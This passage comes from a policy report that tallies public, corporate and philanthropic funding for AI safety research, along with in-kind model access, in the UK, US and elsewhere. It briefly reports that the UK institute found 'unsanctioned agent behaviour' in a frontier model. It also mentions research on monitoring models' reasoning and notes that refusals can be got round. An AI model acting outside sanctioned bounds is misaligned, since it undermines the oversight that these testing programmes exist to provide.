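The UK institute's first grants went mostly to research on how society copes with AI rather than on the models themselves. The government announced £8.5m for the Systemic AI Safety Grants at the Seoul summit in May 2024. It then opened a first phase worth £4m and promised the rest "in due course", according to its *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*.

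More than 300 universities, businesses and non-profits applied for the first phase of the AI Security Institute's grants. According to the institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute chose 20. Each project could receive up to £200,000, so the first phase used its full £4m only if all 20 received the maximum.

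Judging by their titles, about five of the 20 projects study how AI agents behave or make decisions, including one at Oxford on testing and certifying agents that operate a computer. The rest include work on AI in hospitals and courts, training for trade union members, disinformation after security incidents and the privacy risks of smart wearables. Read strictly, the narrow definition would therefore cover roughly £1m of the £4m. The institute's whole budget counts as safety spending in this comparison, so the grants count too, but the case for including them is weaker than for its testing work.

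The second fund, the Challenge Fund, was closer to the institute's own research. It opened in March 2025 with £5m for work on subjects including misuse, the protection of critical systems and human oversight of AI, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. Universities and non-profits anywhere in the world could apply for between £50,000 and £200,000, so the fund could support 25 to 100 projects. It received more than a hundred applications in its first three months, according to the AI Security Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*.

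The AI Security Institute's *Grants* required applicants to propose research that would not happen without the grant. This is a weak test of additionality, because every applicant has a reason to claim that the work depends on the money, and the institute can't observe what the researchers would have done otherwise.

The Challenge Fund's £5m may include the £4.5m left over from the systemic grants. The two sums are similar, and the institute launched the fund while the second phase of the older programme was still outstanding. However, the government described the £5m as fresh funding, which suggests it was separate. If it wasn't, adding the two headline totals counts £4.5m twice.

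Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register of public contracts, shows that the Challenge Fund closed on 1 August 2025. It lists 1 April 2026 as both the start and the end of the contracts, so at least one of those dates must be wrong. The date would make sense as the end, because the financial year ends on 31 March and the institute would then have spent the £5m in 2025–26. That would fit the earlier guess that the fund explains most of the £6m fall in the institute's budget the following year.

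### What £200,000 buys

The systemic grants lasted 12 months, according to *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a notice from C2D3, a data science centre at Cambridge. The table shows how a British university might spend one, with assumed costs in round numbers.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Two postdoctoral researchers for a year, at £55,000 each including pension and employer's taxes | £110,000 |
| A professor's time, one day a fortnight | £12,000 |
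| University overheads such as offices, administration and IT | £40,000 |
| Travel, data and publication | £6,000 |
| Computing | £32,000 |
| Total | £200,000 |

If a high-end AI chip costs £2 an hour to rent, £32,000 buys 16,000 chip-hours, enough to run an eight-chip server for about 12 weeks. Two researchers could use that to adapt and test open models of moderate size, but it is far too little to train a frontier model. A team working on theory could instead spend the money on a third researcher for seven months.

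The same £200,000 would pay for one technical employee at the UK institute for a year, at the upper end of the costs assumed earlier. A grant therefore buys about twice as much researcher time as hiring at the institute, but the academics are usually less experienced and don't have the institute's access to unreleased models.

Twelve months is also a short time for a research project. If a university takes four months to recruit the two researchers, they have eight months left for the project, and they will spend part of that looking for their next job. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, offered up to $800,000 over three years for its smaller safety grants. That is a similar amount per year, but three years is long enough to support most of a doctorate.

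Payment terms matter too, especially for small charities. The Challenge Fund at first paid grantees only after they finished, so a charity with the largest grant would have had to spend £200,000 of its own money before being reimbursed. After applicants complained, the institute switched to monthly payments in arrears, about £16,700 a month for a year-long project of that size. Grantees still have to report on agreed milestones to be paid.

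### The Alignment Project

The institute's largest fund, the Alignment Project, supports research into making AI systems act as intended. It opened in July 2025 with over £15m and offered up to £1m per project, five times the earlier limit, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 grants and another £12m, which brought the total to £27m (the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). The average grant is therefore at most about £450,000.

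The projects range beyond computer science. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Economists at Yale and MIT are applying incentive theory to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method that should give more predictable results than current methods.

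The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60. The success rate was about 7%, much the same as for the systemic grants. At the average grant size, the other 41 shortlisted proposals would have cost about £18m. Some presumably failed on quality, so that is the most the institute could usefully have added from the shortlist.

OpenAI's contribution of $7.5m (about £5.6m) did visibly expand the list of funded projects. It pays for about 12 projects at the average grant size. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that the money would not change the selection process but would let the fund support more of the proposals that experts had already vetted.

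The institute and the government had promised a second round for the summer of 2026. The institute later wrote on the fund's website (AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project*) that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year but expected to offer other academic grants. It also described the whole £27m as awarded. In February, DSIT had called the same sum "available", and in March the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the consortium was distributing "up to" £27m (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If the first round used all of the money, a second would have needed new contributions, which would explain the delay.

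None of these words means the institute has paid the money. An award is firmer than a commitment because it is promised to a particular researcher, but the institute pays it as the work proceeds. Some awards include computing credits, so the institute could pay less than £27m in cash even after every project has finished.

### ARIA's change of direction

The British programme with the largest headline total is *Safeguarded AI*, run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its £59m is about 7% of the £800m that ARIA received for its first five years, a figure given in Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* (2025).

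The original idea was to let people use powerful AI in dangerous settings without having to trust it. For an electricity grid, for example, researchers would first write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise statement of what must never happen to it. An AI system would then propose a way to run the grid and prove that the plan stayed within those limits. A simpler program would check the proof, and operators would use the plan only if the proof passed. But the proof covers only the model, so the plan could still be unsafe if the model doesn't match the real grid.

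ARIA funded work on the mathematics and software. It also funded six teams working on governance and social questions, and nine working on uses such as energy networks and clinical trials. The nine started in 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA also planned to give £18m to one non-profit to build the machine-learning part, with work running from early 2026 to the end of 2027. It paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing bids.

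ARIA then cancelled the award, which was 31% of the programme, and dropped a planned second phase of the work on uses. It said frontier AI had advanced faster than it expected. ARIA had assumed that developers might keep the riskiest systems off the open market, in which case its safer way of using AI would have offered something hard to get elsewhere, but developers released such systems. ARIA concluded that the money would be better spent on general tools for checking AI-written software, which any AI model could use, and on demonstrations in cybersecurity.

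In May 2026, ARIA invited teams to build software with machine-checked proofs of security, for £2.5m to £3.5m each, and sought another team to attack that software, for £2m to £3m, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. A similar call has since opened with no fixed closing date.

The headline figure is still £59m, but ARIA is now funding different work with it. This report lists the cybersecurity awards separately, with the government's other cyber programmes. They could reasonably count as AI safety, since ARIA wants the proofs because AI writes code faster than people can check it, which is a risk from AI itself. But the same reasoning would also include much of the government's Cyber Shield. If ARIA funds three software teams and one attacking team, £9.5m to £13.5m would move to the separate list, leaving about £45m to £50m as safety research.

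The Laboratory for AI Security Research, already on that list, may become harder to count. Its £8.22m is a first round of government money, and the laboratory invites industry to add to it (Sims, in *Government signposts all-new Laboratory for AI Security Research*). The UK institute is also a partner, so some of the work may appear in both organisations' records.

### The American programme

NSF opened its programme in February 2023, before any of the British ones. It planned to spend $20m in total through *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), half in fiscal 2023 and half in fiscal 2024, and to make about nine awards a year. The smaller grants were worth up to $800,000 over three years and the larger ones up to $1.5m over four.

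NSF required applicants to define what it would mean for their system to be safe, list the conditions under which the definition held and provide evidence from experiments or mathematical proof. It refused work that made a system safer only by making it more accurate, and it excluded research on defending systems against attackers. The British funds cover both misuse and security, so a project on stopping users from extracting dangerous information from a chatbot would probably have qualified for British funding but not for NSF's.

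NSF announced awards of $10.9m to 11 projects. Most concern robots, vehicles, power systems and other machines that learn from data, such as a Princeton project on a supervisor that can step in when a self-driving car is about to do something unsafe. Only two, one at Harvard and one at UCLA with the University of Illinois, are explicitly about systems that generate text or other content. At the average grant of about $1m, those two would receive about $2m for work on the kind of model that the safety institutes test. The other projects may still produce methods that apply to such models, since detecting unfamiliar inputs is useful in chatbots as well as cars.

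The $10.9m is close to one year's allocation, so it probably covers only the first round. The second round's deadline was 16 January 2024, and NSF has since archived the programme. Any safety research it has funded since then would have come from its general AI programmes, where it is hard to separate from other work. The old grants are still running, and a four-year project that began in 2024 will not finish until 2028, so NSF's annual payments for this work may well have peaked after it stopped taking applications.

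### European research money

The EU's €9.08m for testing general-purpose models, described earlier, pays for contracts rather than grants. EU research grants come mostly through Horizon Europe, the EU's general research programme, which has funded projects on trustworthy and explainable AI. These projects often concern ordinary machine learning in factories or hospitals, so counting a whole call would overstate AI safety funding under the narrow definition. A fair figure would require checking each grant. The totals below exclude Horizon Europe, so they understate European funding by the amount that would qualify.

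Britain also helps fund these grants. DSIT planned to spend £2.1 billion on EU programmes in 2026–27, mainly so that British researchers can take part. An EU grant to a British university is therefore partly British money.

### Several funders, one pot

Shared funds are easy to double count, as NSF's programme shows. NSF announced $20m, and Open Philanthropy, a large American charitable funder, separately lists a $5m grant to NSF, which NSF would pass on to the projects. The $5m is almost certainly part of the $20m, since NSF presented the programme as a partnership and researchers could never receive more than $20m. The correct entries are therefore $15m of public money and $5m of philanthropy. Adding the government announcement to the charitable grant would give $25m and count the $5m twice.

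The Alignment Project has many more partners, and most have not published what they gave. The institute lists more than a dozen organisations:

- public bodies, among them UK Research and Innovation, ARIA and the Canadian and Australian institutes;
- companies, namely OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic;
- charitable and private funders such as Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

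OpenAI is the only company whose cash contribution is known. Microsoft's is undisclosed, according to National Technology News' *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's AI alignment coalition*.

Subtracting OpenAI's £5.6m leaves at most £21.4m of public money. If all the other new money in February 2026 was also private, the public part falls to £15m. The launch package included up to £5m of cloud credits from Amazon, and the government did not make clear whether these were part of the original £15m. If they were, the public part could be as low as £10m. It could be lower still, because Anthropic and several charities also backed the launch with unknown sums. The plausible range is about £10m to £21m, which the institute could narrow by publishing a table of contributions.

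Canada's contribution can also be counted twice, because it appears in both a Canadian and a British programme. CIFAR, the Canadian research charity, paid for four projects at C$165,000 each, C$660,000 in all. It counts them among the 16 projects in the Canadian institute's own research programme and also describes them as part of the Alignment Project. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta with researchers on two of the four, describes them both ways in the same announcement. Both descriptions are accurate, but adding £27m for Britain, $7.5m for OpenAI and the full Canadian programme would overstate the money available to researchers by about £6m.

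The table gives each programme's headline figure and the most that could have come from the state. A dash means that no source cited here gives the figure.

| Programme | Headline | Public money at most | Awards announced | Value of awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants, from 2024 | £8.5m | £8.5m | 20 | Up to £4m |
| Challenge Fund, 2025 | £5m | £5m | – | – |
| Alignment Project, from 2025 | £27m | £21.4m | 60 | £27m |
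| Safeguarded AI, to 2027 | £59m | £59m | At least 15 teams | – |
| UK total | £99.5m | £93.9m | | |
| NSF, fiscal 2023 and 2024 | $20m | $15m | 11 | $10.9m |

Removing the known private cash makes little difference to the British total, but the other corrections matter more. Excluding the £4.5m of systemic grants that the institute may never have offered reduces the public total to £89.4m. Also moving ARIA's cybersecurity awards to the separate list reduces it to between £76m and £80m, and then using the low figure for the Alignment Project reduces it to about £65m. Spread over the four financial years from 2024–25 to 2027–28, a total of £65m to £80m is £16m to £20m a year.

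The institute probably pays for the systemic grants, the Challenge Fund and its share of the Alignment Project out of its core budget of about £60m a year, which is already counted. ARIA's money comes from a separate line in DSIT's accounts, so the £45m to £50m for Safeguarded AI is the only large sum that can safely be added to the institute's budget. There may still be a small overlap, because ARIA also pays into the Alignment Project and may have taken its contribution from the £59m.

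## Resources in kind: model access, computing credits and staff

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project cash, but most of what AI companies supply to safety institutes never appears in a budget. The most valuable item is access to models before their public release. Companies also provide versions with the safeguards removed, credits for using their models, and technical support. Other parts of government lend specialists and computing time. Without this help, even an institute with a large budget could test only the models that any customer can buy.

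Versions without safeguards matter because a refusal doesn't show whether a model could have answered. A chatbot that declines to explain how to make a virus more infectious may be unable to, or its training may make it refuse, in which case a determined user might find a way round the refusal. If the developer removes the refusals, testers can measure what the model can answer. They can then measure how hard it is to get the same answer from the normal version, which is the only one of these tests a paying customer can do.

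### The agreements and their terms

The UK institute has no legal right to see a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements. The government has also signed memorandums of understanding with individual companies. In the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*, the company undertakes to give the institute priority technical access to its frontier models for 36 months. Under the looser *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* covers, among other things, the company's data on how people use its models. None of these three memorandums is legally binding.

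Google DeepMind has a separate research agreement with the institute. The two share data and ideas and publish together, at first on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer and on AI's economic effects, according to the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*.

The companies have supplied more than these texts require. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Early access lets testers report weaknesses while the company still has time to fix them. In May 2026 a minister told Parliament that the institute was one of the only laboratories in the world to have worked with every frontier company before it released its models. Outsiders can't easily check that claim. In January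 an MP had asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access as Google had for its Gemini 3 model. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no running commentary on which models are under test, according to Parallel Parliament.

The US center signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports that developers often hand over models with reduced safeguards, and that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by that month, some of them on unreleased models. Congress had given the center about $26m by then, counting seven months of fiscal 2026, so an evaluation cost it at most about $650,000 on average. The true average is lower because the center also does other work.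 These figures exclude what the companies spent preparing the models.

Microsoft signed a similar agreement with the UK institute. Since 2024, the center has renegotiated the two older American agreements to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the president's AI plan, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. A new administration can therefore change the purpose of a testing agreement without new legislation.

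Smaller institutes may have to rely on information from other institutes instead of direct access to models. Australia's agreement with the UK, signed in May 2026, covers information on emerging capabilities and good testing practice, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). This information could save a team of 15 to 20 people a great deal of work, but the UK institute presumably can't give others access to a model that a company has lent it.

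### Specialists and supercomputers

Some tests need experts whom an institute could not hire at any salary. Checking whether a model's advice on nuclear or biological weapons is correct takes knowledge that governments keep secret, and the people who have it mostly work for weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies. The US center borrows such people through its TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from across the government who may take part in its evaluations. If five of them worked half time, at an assumed full-time salary of $200,000 a year each, their time would be worth $500,000, or 5% of the center's budget, but losing them would probably do more damage than a 5% budget cut.

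Britain has a comparable pool in LASR, the security research laboratory on the separate list. Its partners include the UK institute, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence ministry's research laboratory, according to Civil Service World's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research*. The British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to exchange expert staff, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. Taxpayers already pay these people through other budgets, as they do the staff Japan's institute borrows, so a total should include either their salaries or the value of the loan, not both.

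Time on national supercomputers works the same way, and it is limited even when it is free. Britain's AI Research Resource, a set of publicly funded supercomputers, gives free time to startups that the government's Sovereign AI Fund supports. In three months it received more than 200 applications for over 67 million hours on AI chips, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). At £2 an hour, the rental price assumed earlier, that time would cost £134m, more than twice the UK institute's annual budget. The startups would certainly have asked for less if they had to pay. Still, with demand that high, any time the institute uses is unavailable to other applicants. It isn't clear how much time, if any, the institute gets.

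### The biosecurity credits

In the largest known gift in kind, OpenAI and Anthropic offered Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200m in credits in October 2026, alongside £100m of public money. The credits belong on the separate list with the lab, but they are still the best example for estimating what such gifts are worth, because the companies put a figure on them.

According to the government's text, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, OpenAI "will provide" £100m in compute and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide "up to" £100m in model credits, access and dedicated technical support combined, so its credits alone could be worth well under £100m. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will contribute expertise and research tools. They put no price on this help,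 so the headline figure excludes it, although a team of experienced scientists might be worth more to the lab than some of the credits.

Some press coverage already treats the credits as money. The summary of TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* says that £200m "will be invested" in the lab, though the article itself correctly refers to credits.

OpenAI's contribution comes partly through Rosalind Biodefense, a programme launched five months earlier. According to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, the company sponsors vetted outside teams to use GPT-Rosalind, its restricted life sciences model, and opens the model to American and allied government bodies that work on public health. Early partners include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which uses the model with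 its own supercomputers to design medical countermeasures. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* adds that OpenAI covers the access costs and that academic, non-profit and government-affiliated teams can apply.

The British lab will be a non-profit with a public health purpose, so it would probably have qualified for some of this help anyway. If so, part of the £100m is the value of help that OpenAI was already giving away.

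Whether the lab could use £200m of credits depends partly on the period they cover, which the companies have not given. Over five years, the credits would come to £40m a year, twice the lab's public money over the same period. With 100 staff, that is £400,000 per person per year, or about £1,800 per working day. Staff would not use up that much by asking a chatbot questions, but they might by running AI agents around the clock or by training biological models on the computing time included in OpenAI's offer.

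### Three values for the same credits

A credit can be valued in three ways. The list price, which is the easiest to find, is what a small customer would pay without a discount. The supplier's cost is what the company spends on chips and electricity to serve the lab's requests. The saving to the lab is what it would otherwise have spent on the same services.

The table shows how far these can differ if the companies spend 30p on running their models for every £1 of list price, and if the lab would have spent £15m of its £100m on commercial AI without the credits. The 30p and £15m figures are invented for the example. The table gives the value of the gift if the lab uses every credit, and if it uses only £60m worth.

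| Way of valuing the credits | Lab uses all £200m | Lab uses £60m |
|---|---|---|
| List price | £200m | £60m |
| Supplier's cost, at 30p in the pound | £60m | £18m |
| Purchases the lab no longer has to make | £15m | £15m |

With full use, the highest figure is 13 times the lowest. Even the supplier's cost is uncertain, because it depends on how busy the supplier is. Serving the lab costs little more than electricity if the chips would otherwise stand idle, but each credit costs close to the full price if the supplier is turning away paying customers for lack of chips. A discount would also change the first row. A customer spending £100m could surely negotiate one, and 30% off would reduce the £200m to £140m.

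The £15m understates the benefit, because free credits also let the lab do work it would not have paid for. If the lab uses £60m of credits, £45m of that is extra use. The lab values the first extra pound of credits at nearly £1, because it was almost worth buying, and the last at almost nothing, because the lab stops when more use no longer helps. If the value falls steadily between the two, the extra use is worth half its list price, or £22.5m, and the whole gift is worth £37.5m to the lab. The same method gives about £108m if the lab has good uses for all £200m.

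These choices change how generous the government looks beside the companies. With the Cabinet Office's headline figure of up to £300m, the public share is one-third. If the lab uses all the credits and they are valued at the supplier's cost, the public share is 63%. If only the cash saving counts, it is 87%. The supplier's cost is the right measure of what the companies gave up. The lab's own estimate of usefulness matters more for judging how much extra research the credits make possible. The list price mainly helps an auditor check whether the companies delivered what they promised.

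The value of credits also depends on their terms. Credits that expire after two years are worth less to a lab that is still hiring, and credits for older models are worth less than credits for the newest. By the time the credits run out, the lab may have built its software around two companies' models and would then have to pay to keep using them. Those payments would benefit the suppliers, so a fair valuation of the gift would subtract some of them.

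### Late, limited and refused access

Early access to a model has no list price because no company sells it. Cases in which institutes went without it give some idea of its value.

European authorities had almost no access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview when it was announced in April 2026. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding security flaws, and shared it only with selected partners. Of the eight European national cybersecurity agencies Politico contacted, only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that the UK institute published its assessment within about a week. Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense* later reported that Anthropic had denied EU regulators access,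 while OpenAI had offered the EU its latest model. Three Japanese banks reportedly got Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister, which suggests that diplomacy influenced who received it.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The order covered even the company's foreign employees in the United States, according to the US Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), in which senators questioned the process. On its face it also covered British government testers. Four days after the order, a minister told the House of Lords that these testers had received both models before release. The department lifted the order within three weeks. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's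 approach volatile and argues that it undercuts global safety. In July a South Korean official told MLex, a regulatory news service, that American influence over model releases had made the leading safety institutes uneasy.

The UK institute lost access on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved American organisations. It was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. In August the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to frontier models would mean for Britain, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, an Azerbaijani summary of a Financial Times report.

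Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official calling this "our policy with every new frontier model". But the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs in a letter that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Both accounts could be true if the White House wanted only to go first. The institute would then have had less time with each model but would still have received it, though an institute that receives a model days before launch can do little to change it.

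The White House had reversed its position by 11 October, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), a newsletter report that draws on The Telegraph. When Narayan announced that testing had resumed, he said that a country that relies on "someone else's technology" must be realistic about how long any arrangement will last (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express).

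The disruption lasted about six weeks from the release of Mythos 5.1. Six weeks of the institute's budget is about £7m, which is the most the government can have wasted on idle testers. The actual waste was smaller because the staff had other models to study. The £7m doesn't include the greater loss, which was information about a model that Anthropic presented as its most advanced for cybersecurity and biology.

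### Depending on the companies under test

A company that submits a model to an institute chooses the version and the date, and it can stop submitting models. The institute's staff know that a damaging report on one model may make it harder to get the next. This can affect what they publish or how they word it, even if no one makes a threat. IAPS lists the first institutes' close relationship with industry among the main criticisms of them, because the relationship, though productive, might affect their impartiality.

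Money and careers add to the problem. OpenAI pays into a grant fund run by an institute that tests its models. Elizabeth Kelly, who led the US center under President Biden, now works for Anthropic. So does Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, who also chaired ARIA, the research agency behind Safeguarded AI. After Clifford resigned from ARIA, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked the government to publish its assessment of such moves and any safeguards it had required. Rishi Sunak, who launched the UK institute as prime minister, is now a senior adviser at Anthropic. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* records no suggestion that he made any decision in office in expectation of the job. That may well be true in every such case, but an official who hopes to join a company has a reason to treat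 it leniently long before it makes an offer. Publishing the assessments, as Byrne asked, would at least let outsiders judge each case.

Some evidence suggests that the UK institute does publish unwelcome results. It reported what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" in Mythos 5, and Anthropic then withheld the next version, Mythos 5.1. The American restrictions explain this much better than retaliation does, since no organisation outside the US got Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access. Published reports can't settle the question, though, because they would not include findings that an institute softened or dropped.

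Defenders of the arrangement reply that no budget could buy this access, and that an institute could not afford to build its own frontier model to practise on, since Anthropic's operating expenses last year were about 150 times the UK institute's budget. They argue that testing with the companies' permission is better than not testing. The companies also have reasons to give permission, because they receive free expert testing, including by people with security clearances. Microsoft's head of responsible AI, Natasha Crampton, said that the US center's expertise complements Microsoft's own. A company that cut off a respected tester would lose that help and attract suspicion.

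This reply addresses the concern about money better than the concern about control. A legal right of access would cost little and would remove the company's power to refuse, but ministers have shown no interest in creating one. When asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). A British law would also not have helped in September, when the obstacle was the White House. An American company facing contradictory orders from London and Washington would almost certainly obey Washington. The EU's AI Office has a legal right of access, but it mostly applies after release, and a company can keep a model out of Europe.

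An institute can depend less on AI companies for access by testing open-weight models, which anyone may download. Testers can study these models and remove their safeguards without the developer's permission. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that lost all its agreements with companies could therefore still learn roughly what the best closed models had been able to do half a year before, but it could not test a closed model's safeguards before release.

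## Philanthropic money for AI safety

Philanthropists were paying for AI safety research years before any government budgeted for it. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, gave about $7m to 37 research teams, mostly from a gift by Elon Musk. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) describes the field's rapid growth in the three years since Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out. The main donors committed roughly $200m in 2024 and $500m in 2025, and their plans for 2026 total between $1.25 billion and $1.8 billion.

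### The main donors, year by year

Most philanthropic money for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building of $168m in 2024 and $351m in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352m in August 2026 alone, as much as in all of 2025. It reports biosecurity commitments separately, at $65m in 2025 and more than $150m so far in 2026, and this report also lists them separately.

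The table combines these totals with figures for other donors from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grant-seekers compiled in the summer of 2026. A dash means neither source gives a figure.

| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168m | $351m | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Under $30m | Over $60m | About $350m |
| Macroscopic Ventures | – | $30m | $100m |
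| Survival and Flourishing Fund, AI only | $13m | $29m | $17m to $34m |
| Schmidt Sciences | – | $10m | $20m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | – | About $10m a year | About $10m a year |
| Manifund | – | $6m | $6m |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4m | About $3m a year | About $3m a year |
| OpenAI Foundation | – | About $0 | Up to $250m |

The 2026 column is much less reliable than the others. Longview advises wealthy donors and directs their gifts. Its running total rose from $89m to $266m in the first half of the year, and the bulletin doubles that $177m increase to estimate the full year. One large gift early in the year could badly distort that estimate. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, plans to give away $100m, but it also funds animal welfare and other causes. The lower total of $1.25 billion includes Longview's money only if it had been directed by June, holds Macroscopic and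 Schmidt Sciences at their 2025 levels, and leaves out the OpenAI Foundation.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has the clearest record of giving before and after 2023. Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site that cites the fund's own grants page, lists $1.9m for 2019, $5.7m for 2020, $19.6m for 2021, $22.4m for 2022 and $31.7m for 2023. These totals cover all causes. In 2024 the fund gave $19.9m, about two-thirds of it for AI safety. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, it recommended $34m for 89 organisations in 2025, with 86% going to AI. The fund's annual giving therefore grew more than tenfold before the first safety institute opened, and has grown very little since.

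The table omits two donors, the AI Safety Fund and the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced the fund in October 2023, with more than $10m from the companies and several philanthropists. If the fund spent $10m over two years, it was about the size of Manifund, an online platform for small grants. FLI received a very large gift in cryptocurrency, and estimates of its yearly giving depend on guesses about how fast it can sell and spend that gift.

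### Commitments and payments

Coefficient Giving counts a grant in full in the year it approves it, as an American agency does when it records an obligation. Many of its grants last for years, including $68m over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, and more than $70m over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. These two grants add about $138m to its commitments, but the two organisations receive only about $58m a year.

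As a rough estimate, if every grant ran for two years and paid out in equal halves, starting in the year of approval, Coefficient Giving's payments would have been about $260m in 2025 and would reach about $675m in 2026, compared with commitments of $351m and $1 billion. Because payments lag behind commitments, they understate the growth in commitments, and recipients would still be spending the 2026 money in 2027 if new grants stopped now. The $675m in payments is a fairer comparison with a safety institute's annual budget than the $1 billion in commitments.

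### How estimates of the total are built

Most published totals start from donors' own grant lists. Compilers pick a year, decide which grants count as AI safety, add them up and guess the figures for donors who publish nothing. Few audit the data. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, for example, took many data points at face value and asked more than five people with inside knowledge for feedback.

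The 2024 total shows how the method works and where it goes wrong. The first three rows below use figures from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. For funders that support several causes, the overview counts only AI safety grants, which reduces SFF from $19.9m to $13.2m and the Long-Term Future Fund from $5.4m to $4m. It also includes NSF's public programme, which was $10m for fiscal 2024, or $7.5m without Open Philanthropy's share. The last two rows are not on the overview's list.

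| Step | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's listed grants | $63.6m | $63.6m |
| Add SFF, AI safety only | $13.2m | $76.8m |
| Add the Long-Term Future Fund, AI safety only | $4.0m | $80.8m |
| Add NSF, without Open Philanthropy's share | $7.5m | $88.3m |
| Add Longview, at its upper limit | $30.0m | $118.3m |
| Replace $63.6m with Coefficient Giving's own total of $168m | $104.4m | $222.7m |

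The last step nearly doubles the estimate without adding any donors. Some of the $104m gap probably comes from how Open Philanthropy labelled its grants. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* reproduces the record of a $1m grant in 2025 to a programme that trains engineers for AI safety jobs. Open Philanthropy filed it under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", so a count of grants under its AI heading would miss it. Coefficient Giving also leaves some grants unpublished and may post others months after approving them.

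The same problem is smaller for 2025. The bulletin adds up the public grants of two Coefficient Giving funds and gets $400m, $49m more than the donor's own total of $351m. One of the funds covers catastrophic risks in general, so the bulletin's figure may include some biosecurity grants. The donor's total covers technical work, security and field-building, and may exclude some policy grants.

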